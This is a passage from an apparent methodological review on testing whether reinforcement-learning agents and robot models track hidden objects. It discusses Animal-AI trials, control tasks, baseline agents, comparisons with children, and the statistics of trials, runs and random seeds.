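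A low score would mean little if these states were simply harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained agents on each kind of altered game. An agent trained with segments already covered earned 77% of the ordinary agent's usual reward, and one trained with a new starting position earned 90%. A suitable policy could therefore still collect plenty of reward after either change. But an agent trained with some enemies removed earned only 14%, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. Its training probably went wrong, so it is a poor standard for judging the ordinary agent in that condition.

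The hidden-food trial is an unreachable state for any agent trained in other arenas, since no sequence of moves can build a wall. Most test states that experimenters build by hand are also unreachable. But being unreachable doesn't determine how strange a state is to the agent. Witty and colleagues estimated strangeness by comparing the network's internal activity in altered states with its activity in training. The agent did worst in the states where the activity differed most.

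If an agent fails in an unfamiliar test state, its policy does not cover that state. This matters to anyone who planned to rely on the agent there, but it is only weak evidence that the agent lacks a particular concept. An agent that stands still in front of an unfamiliar wall may have object permanence but respond badly to the wall's colour. The failure is stronger evidence that the agent lacks object permanence if it succeeds when the wall is equally unfamiliar but transparent.

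The 2024 paper on the training method *Explore-Go* uses the distinction between reachable and unreachable states, and explains how a policy can come to depend on background colour. In the states the agent usually visits, the colour happens to correlate with the correct action. A policy trained only on those states is likely to rely on the colour, and will then do badly with a new background. Training on more of the reachable states makes this less likely, because the agent sees different backgrounds paired with the same correct action.

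Success in an unreachable state is better evidence than success in a familiar one. Amidar always starts the same way, so an agent could score well by repeating a sequence of moves that worked in training. It would be much harder to succeed that way after the experimenter moved the player.

### Choosing states by hand or by search

All the hidden-food scenes so far come from someone's idea of what the agent might be doing instead of tracking the food. An experimenter can also have a program search for states where the agent fails. This takes less imagination, but the program needs a definition of failure that it can check.

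Tappler and colleagues counted losing a life as failure. Their program tried actions from the start of a level, backtracking whenever Mario died, until it found a route to the end. It recorded the *boundary states* along the route, where a wrong move could make death unavoidable. The researchers then placed trained agents in these states, let them play for 40 steps, and repeated each test ten times.

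The agents had different sets of actions to choose from. The agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10% of these tests, and the one with the largest set of actions failed in about 38%. Starting the agents slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that did not appear when they started at the boundary state. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster of computers.

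*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian et al., 2022) presents STARLA, a method that searches whole episodes rather than single states. STARLA repeatedly combines and alters recorded episodes, favouring those with low reward, those that a separate model predicts will end in failure, and those where the agent was least certain which action to take. On two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, it found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes.

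A search can also produce events that could not happen. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that earlier methods that disturb what the agent receives often lead to unrealistic states. They call an episode valid only if every state in it is reachable from the start, and executable only if the agent itself would choose every action in it. The edited Amidar games would not be valid by this definition. Witty and colleagues wanted to know what the agent could do beyond the states it might have practised, while Zolfagharian and colleagues were looking for failures that could occur in use.

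Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a second agent to do the searching. It watched a "demonstrator" and could change the demonstrator's surroundings, for example by taking a block out of a wall to open a shorter path. It kept a running numerical summary of the demonstrator's behaviour and earned reward whenever the summary changed, so it learned to make changes that drew out new behaviour. In new layouts, it predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately than a learner that only watched or one that made random changes. However, the demonstrators followed hand-written rules, such as taking the shortest path, and a trained network may be less consistent. Shu and colleagues also assumed that the demonstrators would always reveal their true skills and goals.

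A search can reveal a failure that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show the cause. Mario may die at a boundary state because the agent misjudged a jump or because it had never been in that position at that speed. The share of failures also doesn't indicate how often the agent fails in ordinary play, since the search picked the states for their difficulty. By contrast, hand-built states, like the cup and chick families, rule out only the policies that someone thought of.

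The two approaches can work together. A program could move the wall and the food within the hidden-food trial and look for arrangements where the agent goes to the wrong side. If most errors occurred when the food fell close to the partition, the experimenter could write down a new rival policy and build a trial to test it.

In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) object that experimenters using Animal-AI have to place everything by hand, so agents may overfit to fixed layouts. Their environment varies each task at random, and a number called a seed lets others recreate the same version. In their object-permanence task, food moves behind a wall that has a barrier behind it, and there is a hole on the side without food. They have also set aside some seeds for later tests. Their objection applies less to the 2025 version of Animal-AI, which includes a tool for generating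 task variations.

### Checks before the first run

The food must be out of sight in every image the agent receives between the hiding and the choice. As a first check, suppose the camera is half a unit above the floor. From the start position, the agent's line of sight over the top of the wall passes above the food at a height of 0.5 + 3.5 × 25/20 ≈ 4.9 units, and the food is only one unit tall. The line gets steeper as the agent approaches the wall, which hides the food even better. The agent can see round the left end only when x is below 6, and by then it has made its choice.

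A geometric check can miss a shadow or reflection that reveals where the food is. To catch such clues, the experimenter can play the same scripted actions twice, once with the food on the left and once with it on the right, and compare the two sets of images. After the food has landed, the images should match pixel for pixel until the agent passes an end of the wall. Any difference during that period may give the agent a clue.

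The agent must also be able to see the food before it disappears. Many agents receive low-resolution images; Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained theirs on images of 64 by 64 pixels. At that resolution, if the camera had a 60-degree field of view, the falling food in this trial would be only about two pixels wide. An agent that missed the food would have to guess, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the agent lacked the concept. Using a larger ball of food would reduce this risk.

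Next, the experimenter should confirm that the task can be solved. Animal-AI lets a person play it from the agent's viewpoint or see the whole arena from above. The overhead view helps catch misplaced objects, since the program moves any that overlap in the configuration file. The partition in this trial touches the wall, so a small error in its position could send it to another part of the arena and let the agent walk freely between the two sides. A design tool marks overlapping objects with a red border, and leaving a tiny gap between the partition and the wall prevents the overlap. The experimenter should also watch where the food comes to rest, in case it bounces or rolls out.

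If no person is available to play, a search like the one Tappler and colleagues used may find a sequence of actions that reaches the food. Finding one proves that the task is possible, but not that the agent can do it with the images it receives.

Finally, only the hiding itself should indicate the correct side. The wall needs the same colour and texture along its whole length, and the food should fall on each side equally often. The length of the freeze, the agent's starting angle and the order of trials must not correlate with the correct side. Leaving such details to chance is risky in a small set of trials. If each of eight trials randomly uses one of two wall colours, the colour will perfectly predict the side in one of every 128 sets on average. With ten such details varying independently, the chance that at least one perfectly predicts the side is about 7.5%. It is safer to build the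 trials in mirrored pairs, so that every colour, freeze and starting angle appears once with the food on the left and once with it on the right.

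## Control tasks and comparison agents

An agent may fail the hidden-food trial because it steers badly, or pass it by luck. To interpret either result, the experimenter has to know how the same agent does on easier tasks and how other agents do on this one.

| Comparison | Question | Example for food behind a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | Can the agent see, move and approach food? | Food on an open floor |
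| Control tasks | Can it manage this layout when the food is in view? | The same arena with a transparent wall |
| Random agents | How often does aimless movement succeed? | An agent that picks its moves by chance |
| Heuristic agent | How far can simple rules get without the concept? | An agent that approaches food it can see and steers round walls |
| Humans | Is the task fair to someone who has the concept? | A child who plays with the agent's camera view |

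### Setting a standard for the test

A control task usually leaves the food in view, so the agent does not need object permanence to find it. An agent that passes the control but fails the test has trouble only when the food is out of sight. If an agent fails both, the results provide almost no evidence about object permanence, but basic tasks can help show why it fails.

The control score also gives a rough prediction for the test. Let m be the agent's success rate on the controls and k the number of equally likely hiding places. An agent that gets only one choice should pass about m/k of the tests if it has to guess, and about m if it knows where the food is. With two hiding places and a control score of 90%, the predictions are 45% and 90%. With a control score of 10%, they are 5% and 10%, and the experimenter would need many more trials to tell them apart. Both predictions assume that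 hiding the food does not make the task harder in some other way.

*Random agents* choose their movements by chance. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues provide some for Animal-AI because chance performance in a complex arena is hard to calculate. But an agent that moves aimlessly rarely gets as far as making a choice, so it can score much lower than a competent agent that guesses.

In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) ran random actions on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, most of which require the robot to remember something it can no longer see. The random actions succeeded once in 4,500 episodes. They also tested a model that had learned from recorded demonstrations and received only the current camera images. On seven tasks with a choice between equally likely options, the model succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes. That is far better than random actions, but a robot that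 handled objects perfectly and guessed which option was correct would have succeeded in about 35.

A *heuristic agent* follows rules that a person wrote, so the experimenter knows that it lacks the concept. Its score shows how much of a test an agent can pass with those rules. Other rules might pass more, so a trained agent that beats one heuristic agent could still be following a different policy that also lacks the concept.

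Human players help to check the task. If people fail, the images may be unclear or the controls awkward. If they succeed, the task is at least possible for someone who has the concept and sees what the agent sees. But a child brings years of experience with objects and can understand spoken instructions, so a child scoring higher than the agent doesn't show that the child learns faster.

### Ten trained agents and thirty children

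Voudouris and colleagues used all five comparisons with the cup, grid and chick tasks. An earlier comparison, which lacked explicit controls, had used 90 tests of object permanence for agents and only four for children. Their 2024 study used 1,830 for agents and 38 for children. The researchers expected the children to do well throughout and the trained agents to do well only on basic and control tasks. They would accept robust evidence of object permanence only if an agent beat both the random agents and the heuristic agent.

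They trained agents with two learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that lead to reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the environment, which it uses to predict future states and rewards from past ones. They trained five agents with each algorithm, one for each training curriculum.

| Agent number | Basic tasks in training | Control tasks in training | Hidden-food tests in training | Training steps |
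|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | None | 2 million |
| 2 | All | 300 | None | 4 million |
| 3 | All | All | None | 8 million |
| 4 | All | 300 | 300 | 6 million |
| 5 | All | All | 300 | 10 million |

There were five kinds of random agent. Three repeatedly walked some distance and then turned, while two picked an action and repeated it for a while. The heuristic agent approached any food it could see, turned away from death zones, and steered around any wall in its way. It had no memory, so once the food disappeared, it could not use anything it had seen earlier.

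The children were 4 to 7 years old, and half of them were 5. They used a hand-held controller to help "Farmer John" collect fruit while avoiding lava. They could repeat a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks as often as they liked before starting the hidden-food tests. Half took the tests in one random order and half in the reverse order, with breaks and stickers along the way. Three children did not finish, and the researchers kept their partial results.

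The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the comparison groups and by the most informative trained agents.

| | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Heuristic agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
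| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |

The children did about as well with hidden food as with visible food. The heuristic agent did worse in all three families when the food was hidden, as expected if these tests require an ability it lacks. No trained agent passed more than about 7% of the hidden cup tests or 6% of the hidden grid tests. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did better than the random agents on the hidden chick tests, but worse than the heuristic agent.

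More training did not reliably help. PPO 5 and Dreamer 5 trained the most and on the widest range of tasks, but passed only 5% and 10% of the basic tasks and none of the hidden cup or chick tests. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that none of the trained agents showed robust object permanence, at least with the settings and curricula they used.

### How well the scores support that conclusion

The best evidence comes from Dreamer 1 on the grid tasks. It had trained only on basic tasks, so the visible and hidden versions were both new to it. It passed 44% of the visible versions and just under 4% of the hidden ones. If an agent can't leave a hole once it has dropped in, guessing which hole held the food would lower the 44% pass rate to between 11% (44/4) with four holes and about 4% (44/12) with twelve. Dreamer 1 could often reach the food in this layout, but there is no sign that seeing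 the food fall helped it choose a hole.

Dreamer 3's scores, 70% on the visible grid tasks and 6% on the hidden ones, appear to be even stronger evidence, but its training included every control task and no hidden-food tests. The drop could therefore reflect how familiar the tasks were as well as whether the food was visible.

Dreamer 3's other failures are harder to interpret. It passed 18% of the basic tasks, about half the random agents' score, even though it had trained on all of them. It also passed about 1% of the visible cup tasks, so its score of zero on the hidden ones doesn't show whether it has object permanence. The training step counts would fit a schedule of 2 million steps on the basic tasks followed by 2 million on each later batch. If so, the agent may have lost its basic skills while training on the control tasks.

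Comparing an agent's scores on visible and hidden tasks isn't enough to establish object permanence. Dreamer 4 passed 27% of the visible chick tasks and 25% of the hidden ones, and an agent with object permanence should show a similarly small difference. But Dreamer 4 had trained on some of the hidden tests, and the heuristic agent, which has no memory, passed 49% of the hidden tests. The heuristic agent could probably find the food in many arenas by steering round walls until the food came into view.

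The chick tests are therefore a weak way to detect the concept. The children passed only 1.4 times as many of them as the heuristic agent did, compared with about 5 times as many hidden cup tests and 18 times as many hidden grid tests. These ratios are approximate because the children played only a small selection of the tasks. Still, passing a hidden grid test is much better evidence of the concept than passing a hidden chick test.

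Oddly, the children did worse on the visible cup task (47%) than on the hidden ones (61%), although the difference was not statistically significant. They played only one visible cup task, during the tutorial, when they were still learning the game's controls. In some control tasks, transparent walls kept the food in view but blocked the way to it, which may itself be confusing. Whatever the cause, this control does not reliably estimate how well a child could do if object permanence were no obstacle.

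The scores also show only whether an agent passed, which meant reaching all the food before time ran out. An agent that chose the correct ramp and then got stuck would therefore fail, just like one that chose the wrong ramp. Voudouris and colleagues recorded the agents' positions and analysed their choices, but left those results out of the short paper. Because these agents moved so badly, their choices might be more informative than their passes.

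The researchers trained only one agent for each combination of algorithm and curriculum, which is too few to separate the effect of the curriculum from luck in training. They also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They compared trained agents with random agents 51 times, not counting comparisons where the p-value was undefined. Even if no agent differed from chance, two or three of those comparisons would be expected to fall below 0.05. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 each scored significantly better than the random agents at that threshold on the hidden grid tests, with 11 passes out of 192. This is weak evidence, especially since both passed less often than guessing would predict from Dreamer 3's control score.

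The overall percentages are misleading, as average reward can be, because two of the seven groups, the hidden cup tests and the visible chick tasks, make up 71% of all the tasks the agents played. Dreamer 4 scores higher overall than Dreamer 1, at 15.25% to 13.30%, but if every group had equal weight, Dreamer 1 would lead by about 22% to 15%. The children's overall score of 73.63% comes from a different mix of tasks, most of them with hidden food.

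The researchers reported that no trained agent met their standard for robust evidence of object permanence, and these problems do not undermine that finding. But the study cannot show that all ten agents lacked the concept, because most of them also failed the controls. It also cannot show that reinforcement learning is unable to produce the concept.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or can do, from *performance*, what it actually does on a particular occasion. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. A machine might fail a task because of how it receives images or produces actions, even if it has the competence the task is meant to test. Baillargeon and colleagues had earlier made much the same point about infants who do not search under a cloth for a hidden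 object.

The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. If an agent fails, its defenders can blame its vision. If its vision turns out to be good enough, they can blame its steering, its memory or a detail of the test such as the colour of the wall. If every failure can be explained this way, no result can count against the claim that the agent has the concept.

The excuse is reasonable if the limitation is specific and testable. Poor steering, for example, would explain Dreamer 3's failures on the hidden cup tests, since the agent also failed the visible ones, but not the grid results, where it reached visible food 70% of the time.

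A defender could then suggest that Dreamer 3 is not used to deep holes. To test this, the experimenter could keep the holes deep but use food tall enough to stick out. If Dreamer 3 still failed, the unfamiliar holes could be the problem. If it succeeded, the defender might suggest that it forgets the location on the way down the ramp, and the experimenter could test that by starting it closer to the holes. Each trial could support the defence or count against it.

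No set of controls will prove that an agent lacks a competence, because someone can always suggest another limitation that might explain its failure. But if nobody has found a situation where the agent uses a concept, claiming that it has the concept does little to help predict its behaviour. Anyone who demands a control for every failure should apply the same standard to success, and accept that Dreamer 4 may have passed the chick tests through practice or by steering round walls.

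### The same algorithms on other Animal-AI tasks

Dreamer-v3 can do well in Animal-AI when it can see what it needs. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3 and PPO for a million steps on a foraging task in which a tree at the centre of the arena drops ten pieces of food. Over 100 test episodes, both algorithms did much better than a random agent, and Dreamer-v3's scores did not differ significantly from those of a heuristic agent that headed for food and freed itself when stuck.

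In another experiment, the agent had to press a button to release food and then collect it. Dreamer-v3 learned to do this, and did better when training began with the agent right in front of the button and moved it further away in stages. Without these stages, PPO did not learn to press the button, and even with them it did not do significantly better than chance.

The heuristic agent did not differ significantly from chance on the button task either, but it had less information about the button than the trained agents. Its 45 simulated rays could locate the button but not show which side to press, while the trained agents received camera images in which colour marked the correct side. A trained agent can therefore beat a heuristic agent because it has better information, without having any concept that the heuristic agent lacks. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should give the heuristic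 agent the same information wherever possible.

The paper also reports results on the 900 tasks from the Animal-AI competition, which fall into ten levels of increasing difficulty. Each level has 30 tasks, each with three variants. The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on one variant of every task, for 25 million steps in total, then tested them on all three, so a third of the test had appeared in training.

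Even so, Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on only four levels: food retrieval, preferences, generalisation, and internal modelling, which repeats earlier tasks with periods of darkness. It did not do better than chance on the object permanence and working memory level. The heuristic agent also did well on internal modelling, so a good score on that level doesn't require an agent to track objects it cannot see.

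Dreamer-v3 would have ranked 25th among the 64 competition entries, the heuristic agent 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st. The two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, were also based on PPO but had custom designs and training. They did better than the newer Dreamer-v3 agent across the levels, although their developers had not seen the test tasks. PPO's low rank therefore reflects this particular agent and its training more than the algorithm.

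Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 played four tasks from each level. They too found three levels difficult, including the ones that test object permanence and working memory. Since children of that age have object permanence, low scores on that level must come partly from other demands of the tasks.

### Later tests with hidden objects

The 2024 scores come from ten agents with short training runs and do not set a limit on what trained agents can do in 2026. Many of the newer tests use robot arms instead of creatures in an arena. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 simulated tasks, including a shell game that tests object permanence. For five steps, the robot sees a ball in one of three positions. Mugs then cover all three positions, and the robot has to touch the mug with the ball under it.

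To check that every task was solvable, the researchers trained PPO agents that received the full state of the simulation, including the hidden information. These agents succeeded 100% of the time, which rules out impossible tasks, as a human player's success might. It does not show that the camera images are clear enough for an agent to solve the tasks.

They also trained PPO agents on camera images with and without memory. In one task, a coloured cube appears, vanishes for five steps, and then reappears among cubes of other colours. With three cubes, the agent with memory did better. With five or nine, both agents' success rates fell almost to zero. Guessing would have succeeded 20% or 11% of the time, so forgetting the colour cannot be the only reason they failed.

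The shell game also revealed a rival policy in robot models that learn from demonstrations. One of these models, OpenVLA, keeps no record of earlier images. It touched the correct mug in 47% of episodes when it planned eight actions at a time, but in only 12% when it planned four. Guessing would succeed in 33%. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a long plan made while the ball is still visible can carry the arm towards the right mug after the ball is covered. The robot then doesn't need to remember where the ball was, just as a creature already facing the correct screen doesn't need to remember which screen to choose.

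The same researchers also tried to isolate memory with a real robot arm. They trained a separate version of another model, π0.5, for each of three tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Touched the correct cube (30 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Pick the cube of a named colour while all three remain in view | 100% |
| Changing scene | See one cube, then pick it after the experimenters throw in two others | 63% |
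| Hidden | See one cube, then pick it after the experimenters cover and shuffle all three | 10% |

Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that memory was the main cause of failure in the hidden task. The visible task shows that the robot could reach a cube and tell the colours apart. But a robot that had forgotten the colour and picked a cube at random would be right about ten times in 30, and this one was right only three times. Random picking would give a result that bad less than 1% of the time, so something besides forgetting probably went wrong. A closer control would keep the covering and shuffling but name the correct colour in the instruction. If the robot still failed, the disruption to the scene would be a likely cause.

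In another kind of comparison, the experimenter changes only the agent. In a 2026 experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues added a memory to a version of OpenVLA and compared the model with and without it. Mean success rose from 42% to 84% on five tasks the model had trained on, and from 7% to 23% on 18 new ones. The gain on familiar tasks is clear evidence that the lack of memory limited the original model. The much lower scores on new tasks suggest that memory is only part of what a robot needs to solve them.

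Hidden objects remain difficult in other recent tests. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that its tasks with hidden states are still hard for robot policies with memory, although a new method improved the results. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares object permanence in 14 systems that generate video but choose no actions, using 300 questions and human ratings. A video in which a ball correctly reappears from behind a wall is evidence about what the system predicts, but an agent also has to use such a prediction to decide where to go.

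## Counting choices, repeated trials and retrained agents

To quantify the agent's behaviour in the test states and their controls, it is worth recording for each trial whether the agent got the food, which option it committed to first, and the path it took. Animal-AI reports the agent's position, velocity and reward at every step, so a single log can supply all three.

Getting the food and choosing the correct cup are different measures, because getting the food also requires navigation. An agent that guesses among three cups chooses correctly a third of the time, but the random agents that Voudouris and colleagues tested passed only 6.65% of the hidden cup tests. If those agents had no preference among the cups, they navigated successfully in only about 20% of tests, since a third of 20% is about 6.7%.

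An agent that passed 20% of the tests would therefore do three times as well as the random agents, but it could still be guessing which ramp to take if it handled the ramps 60% of the time. Scoring its first choice separates the ability to choose the right ramp from the ability to handle it. The experimenter might define the choice as the first ramp whose top edge the agent crosses, and record "no choice" if it never crosses one. The "no choice" trials belong in the report too, because if an agent often gets stuck on the left-hand ramp, leaving them out would remove mostly trials in which it went left and distort the score.

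An agent's path helps to explain its choice. An agent that goes straight to the correct ramp behaves differently from one that follows the fence and climbs the first ramp it meets, even if both end up in the same place.

### How many correct choices are enough

Suppose an agent faces 30 different three-cup states and chooses correctly in X of them. If it guesses, with a chance of 1/3 each time, the probability of at least k correct choices is

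P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(30, j) (1/3)^j (2/3)^(30−j), summed from j = k to 30,

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of 30. Guessing produces 15 or more correct choices with probability 0.043, and 14 or more with probability 0.090. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the agent needs at least 15.

A trained agent without the concept may always go to the left-hand cup instead of guessing at random. If the experimenter drew the correct cup at random for each state, this agent's score would vary just as a guesser's does, and the calculation would still hold. But if each cup held the food exactly ten times, the agent would always score ten.

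Fifteen out of 30 is only marginal evidence. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from 33% to 67%, and its lower end is just below one in three. The more familiar textbook interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors, which works badly for small samples. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on evaluating language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of small tests and found that these textbook intervals were usually too narrow. With 100 questions, the supposedly 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For an agent that gets ten out of ten, the textbook interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

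An agent's score is more informative when compared with its own score on matched controls than with chance. Suppose agents C and D both choose correctly in 15 of the 30 hidden-food states. In the matched controls, where the walls are transparent, C chooses correctly in 27 of 30 and D in 16 of 30.

| | Food visible | Food hidden | Difference | 95% Bayesian interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
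| Agent C | 27/30 | 15/30 | 40 points | about 16 to 57 points |
| Agent D | 16/30 | 15/30 | 3 points | about −21 to 27 points |

Hiding the food clearly hurts agent C. If C could only guess once the food was out of sight, it would lose about 57 points, which is right at the end of the interval. C may be using some information about where the food went, but 30 states are too few to be confident. D's small difference does not establish object permanence, because D often chooses wrongly even when it can see the food, and the interval includes a substantial loss.

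These intervals treat the two sets of trials as unrelated. If each hidden-food state has a matching transparent version, the experimenter can compare them pair by pair. Suppose C succeeds only with visible food in 13 pairs, succeeds only with hidden food in one, and gets the same result in both versions of the other 16. If hiding the food made no difference, each of the 14 pairs with differing results would be equally likely to favour visible or hidden food. The probability of 13 or more favouring visible food would be about 0.0009.

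### What counts as an independent observation

Running the same state again may add no information. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same observations, so in a deterministic simulator it repeats its whole path. Three hundred runs spread evenly over ten states then give only ten independent data points. If the agent is right in five of the ten states, it will make 150 correct choices out of 300, which seems far beyond chance when one guess in three is correct. But a guesser would be right in five or more of the ten states about 21% of the time.

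Near-copies of a state cause a milder version of this problem. If an agent ignores wall colour, changing only the colour repeats the same test.

Many policies do choose partly at random, and repeated runs then help to estimate how often the agent is right in a particular state. Let b be the variance between states in the agent's probability of success, and w the average variance between runs of the same state. With n states and r runs of each, the variance of the agent's average score is

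b/n + w/(nr).

Extra runs of each state shrink only the second term. Suppose the agent's probability of success averages 60% across states, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Then b is 0.09 and w is 0.15. Ten runs of each of 30 states give a standard error of 5.9 points, while one run of each of 300 states gives 2.8 points for the same total number of runs.

This assumes that the experimenter wants to generalise to other states of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out statistical methods for this problem. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on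 the wider population. For the agent above, the standard error for the 30 fixed states alone would be only 2.2 points, because the variation between states would no longer count.

The claim determines what the experimenter has to repeat.

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This agent usually chooses correctly in these 30 states | Runs of each state, if the agent or simulator is partly random |
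| This agent usually chooses correctly in states of this kind | Different states |
| This training method usually produces agents that choose correctly | Training, with a new seed each time, followed by tests in many states |

Agents built on language models are rarely deterministic in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, in 12 combinations of model, software and settings. Within a combination, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs still varied at temperature 0, which should make a model always pick its most probable next word, because small numerical differences between runs can change which word is most probable. The paper recommends running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected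 difference.

These repeated runs still belong to the same task. *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological data, runs each of its 394 problems three times and treats the average for each problem as one observation. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) treats 180 runs as repeated measurements of 60 test items. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the variation between tasks and between runs separately, which shows whether new tasks or more runs would help more.

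### Retraining with a new seed

One agent can be observed thousands of times, but it is still only one product of its training method. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single laboratory rat and a training algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Watching one rat in a maze is not enough to describe the whole subspecies. Agents trained the same way differ because each network starts with different random values and then has different experiences.

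Training with only a few seeds can miss agents that fail rarely but badly. Patterson and colleagues trained agents with the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation problem, and about 5% of the runs turned out very badly. A set of ten runs would include no bad ones about 60% of the time, making DQN look better and more consistent than it is. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately in this case. *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, found that confidence intervals computed by resampling were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

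Neither number is a universal minimum. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number from the size of the difference and the risk of error that the experimenter will accept. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, gives a rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Each method needs 16 × sd²/gap² runs, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. If the standard deviation between seeds is 20 points, as it was for one of the memory designs that Lampinen and colleagues tested, detecting a 20-point gap takes 16 agents from each method, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 64.

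Someone who wants to know about one finished agent, perhaps because they plan to use it, needs to test it in more states but does not need to train more agents with new seeds.

### A thousand agents in a small maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how much a test result can depend on the random seed. In an earlier experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they seemed to follow colour more than shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes.

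They first made the maze smaller and removed its dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without passing over the other. They also redrew the objects, because shrinking the original maze's image for the agent had made line objects invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so the agent often wasn't choosing between two visible objects. The smaller maze cut training from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train so many agents.

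In each main experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent typically needed four steps and a random one 96, so they could use the step count to distinguish a change of preference from a loss of skill.

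The researchers also checked how often an agent reached an object by accident. When one of the two objects was invisible, agents still stepped on it first about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference for an object.

When agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, so the seed alone caused the differences between agents.

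The explanation is that the agents receive each point of an image as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking for red, green or both, all of which work equally well in training. An agent that looks for green should prefer a green line to a red one, and a yellow gem to a red line, because yellow contains green. An apparent preference for yellow over red, or for a line over a gem, could therefore come from looking for green.

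Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought the coloured textures in the background had made some of these habits more common than others. They trained 100 new agents with a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

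That leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, as we would expect if it were searching for green, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, which we would not expect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned something about shape. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

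They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colours, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent navigated reliably and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so this agent's strong preference is very unlikely to be noise. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the true rate is one in 512, an experimenter who trained 100 agents would have an 82% chance of finding none.

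### Choosing what to show

All these calculations assume that the experimenter reports every result, or at least did not pick results for how they look. An agent that guesses in ten three-cup trials has a 98% chance of choosing the right cup at least once. A video of that one trial, in which the agent watches food disappear and goes straight to the right cup, can be very convincing.

Picking states after seeing the behaviour has a similar effect. Suppose the experimenter tests a guessing agent on ten sets of 30 states, each with a different wall colour, and reports only the best set. The chance that at least one set reaches 15 correct choices is about 36%, compared with 4.3% for a single set.

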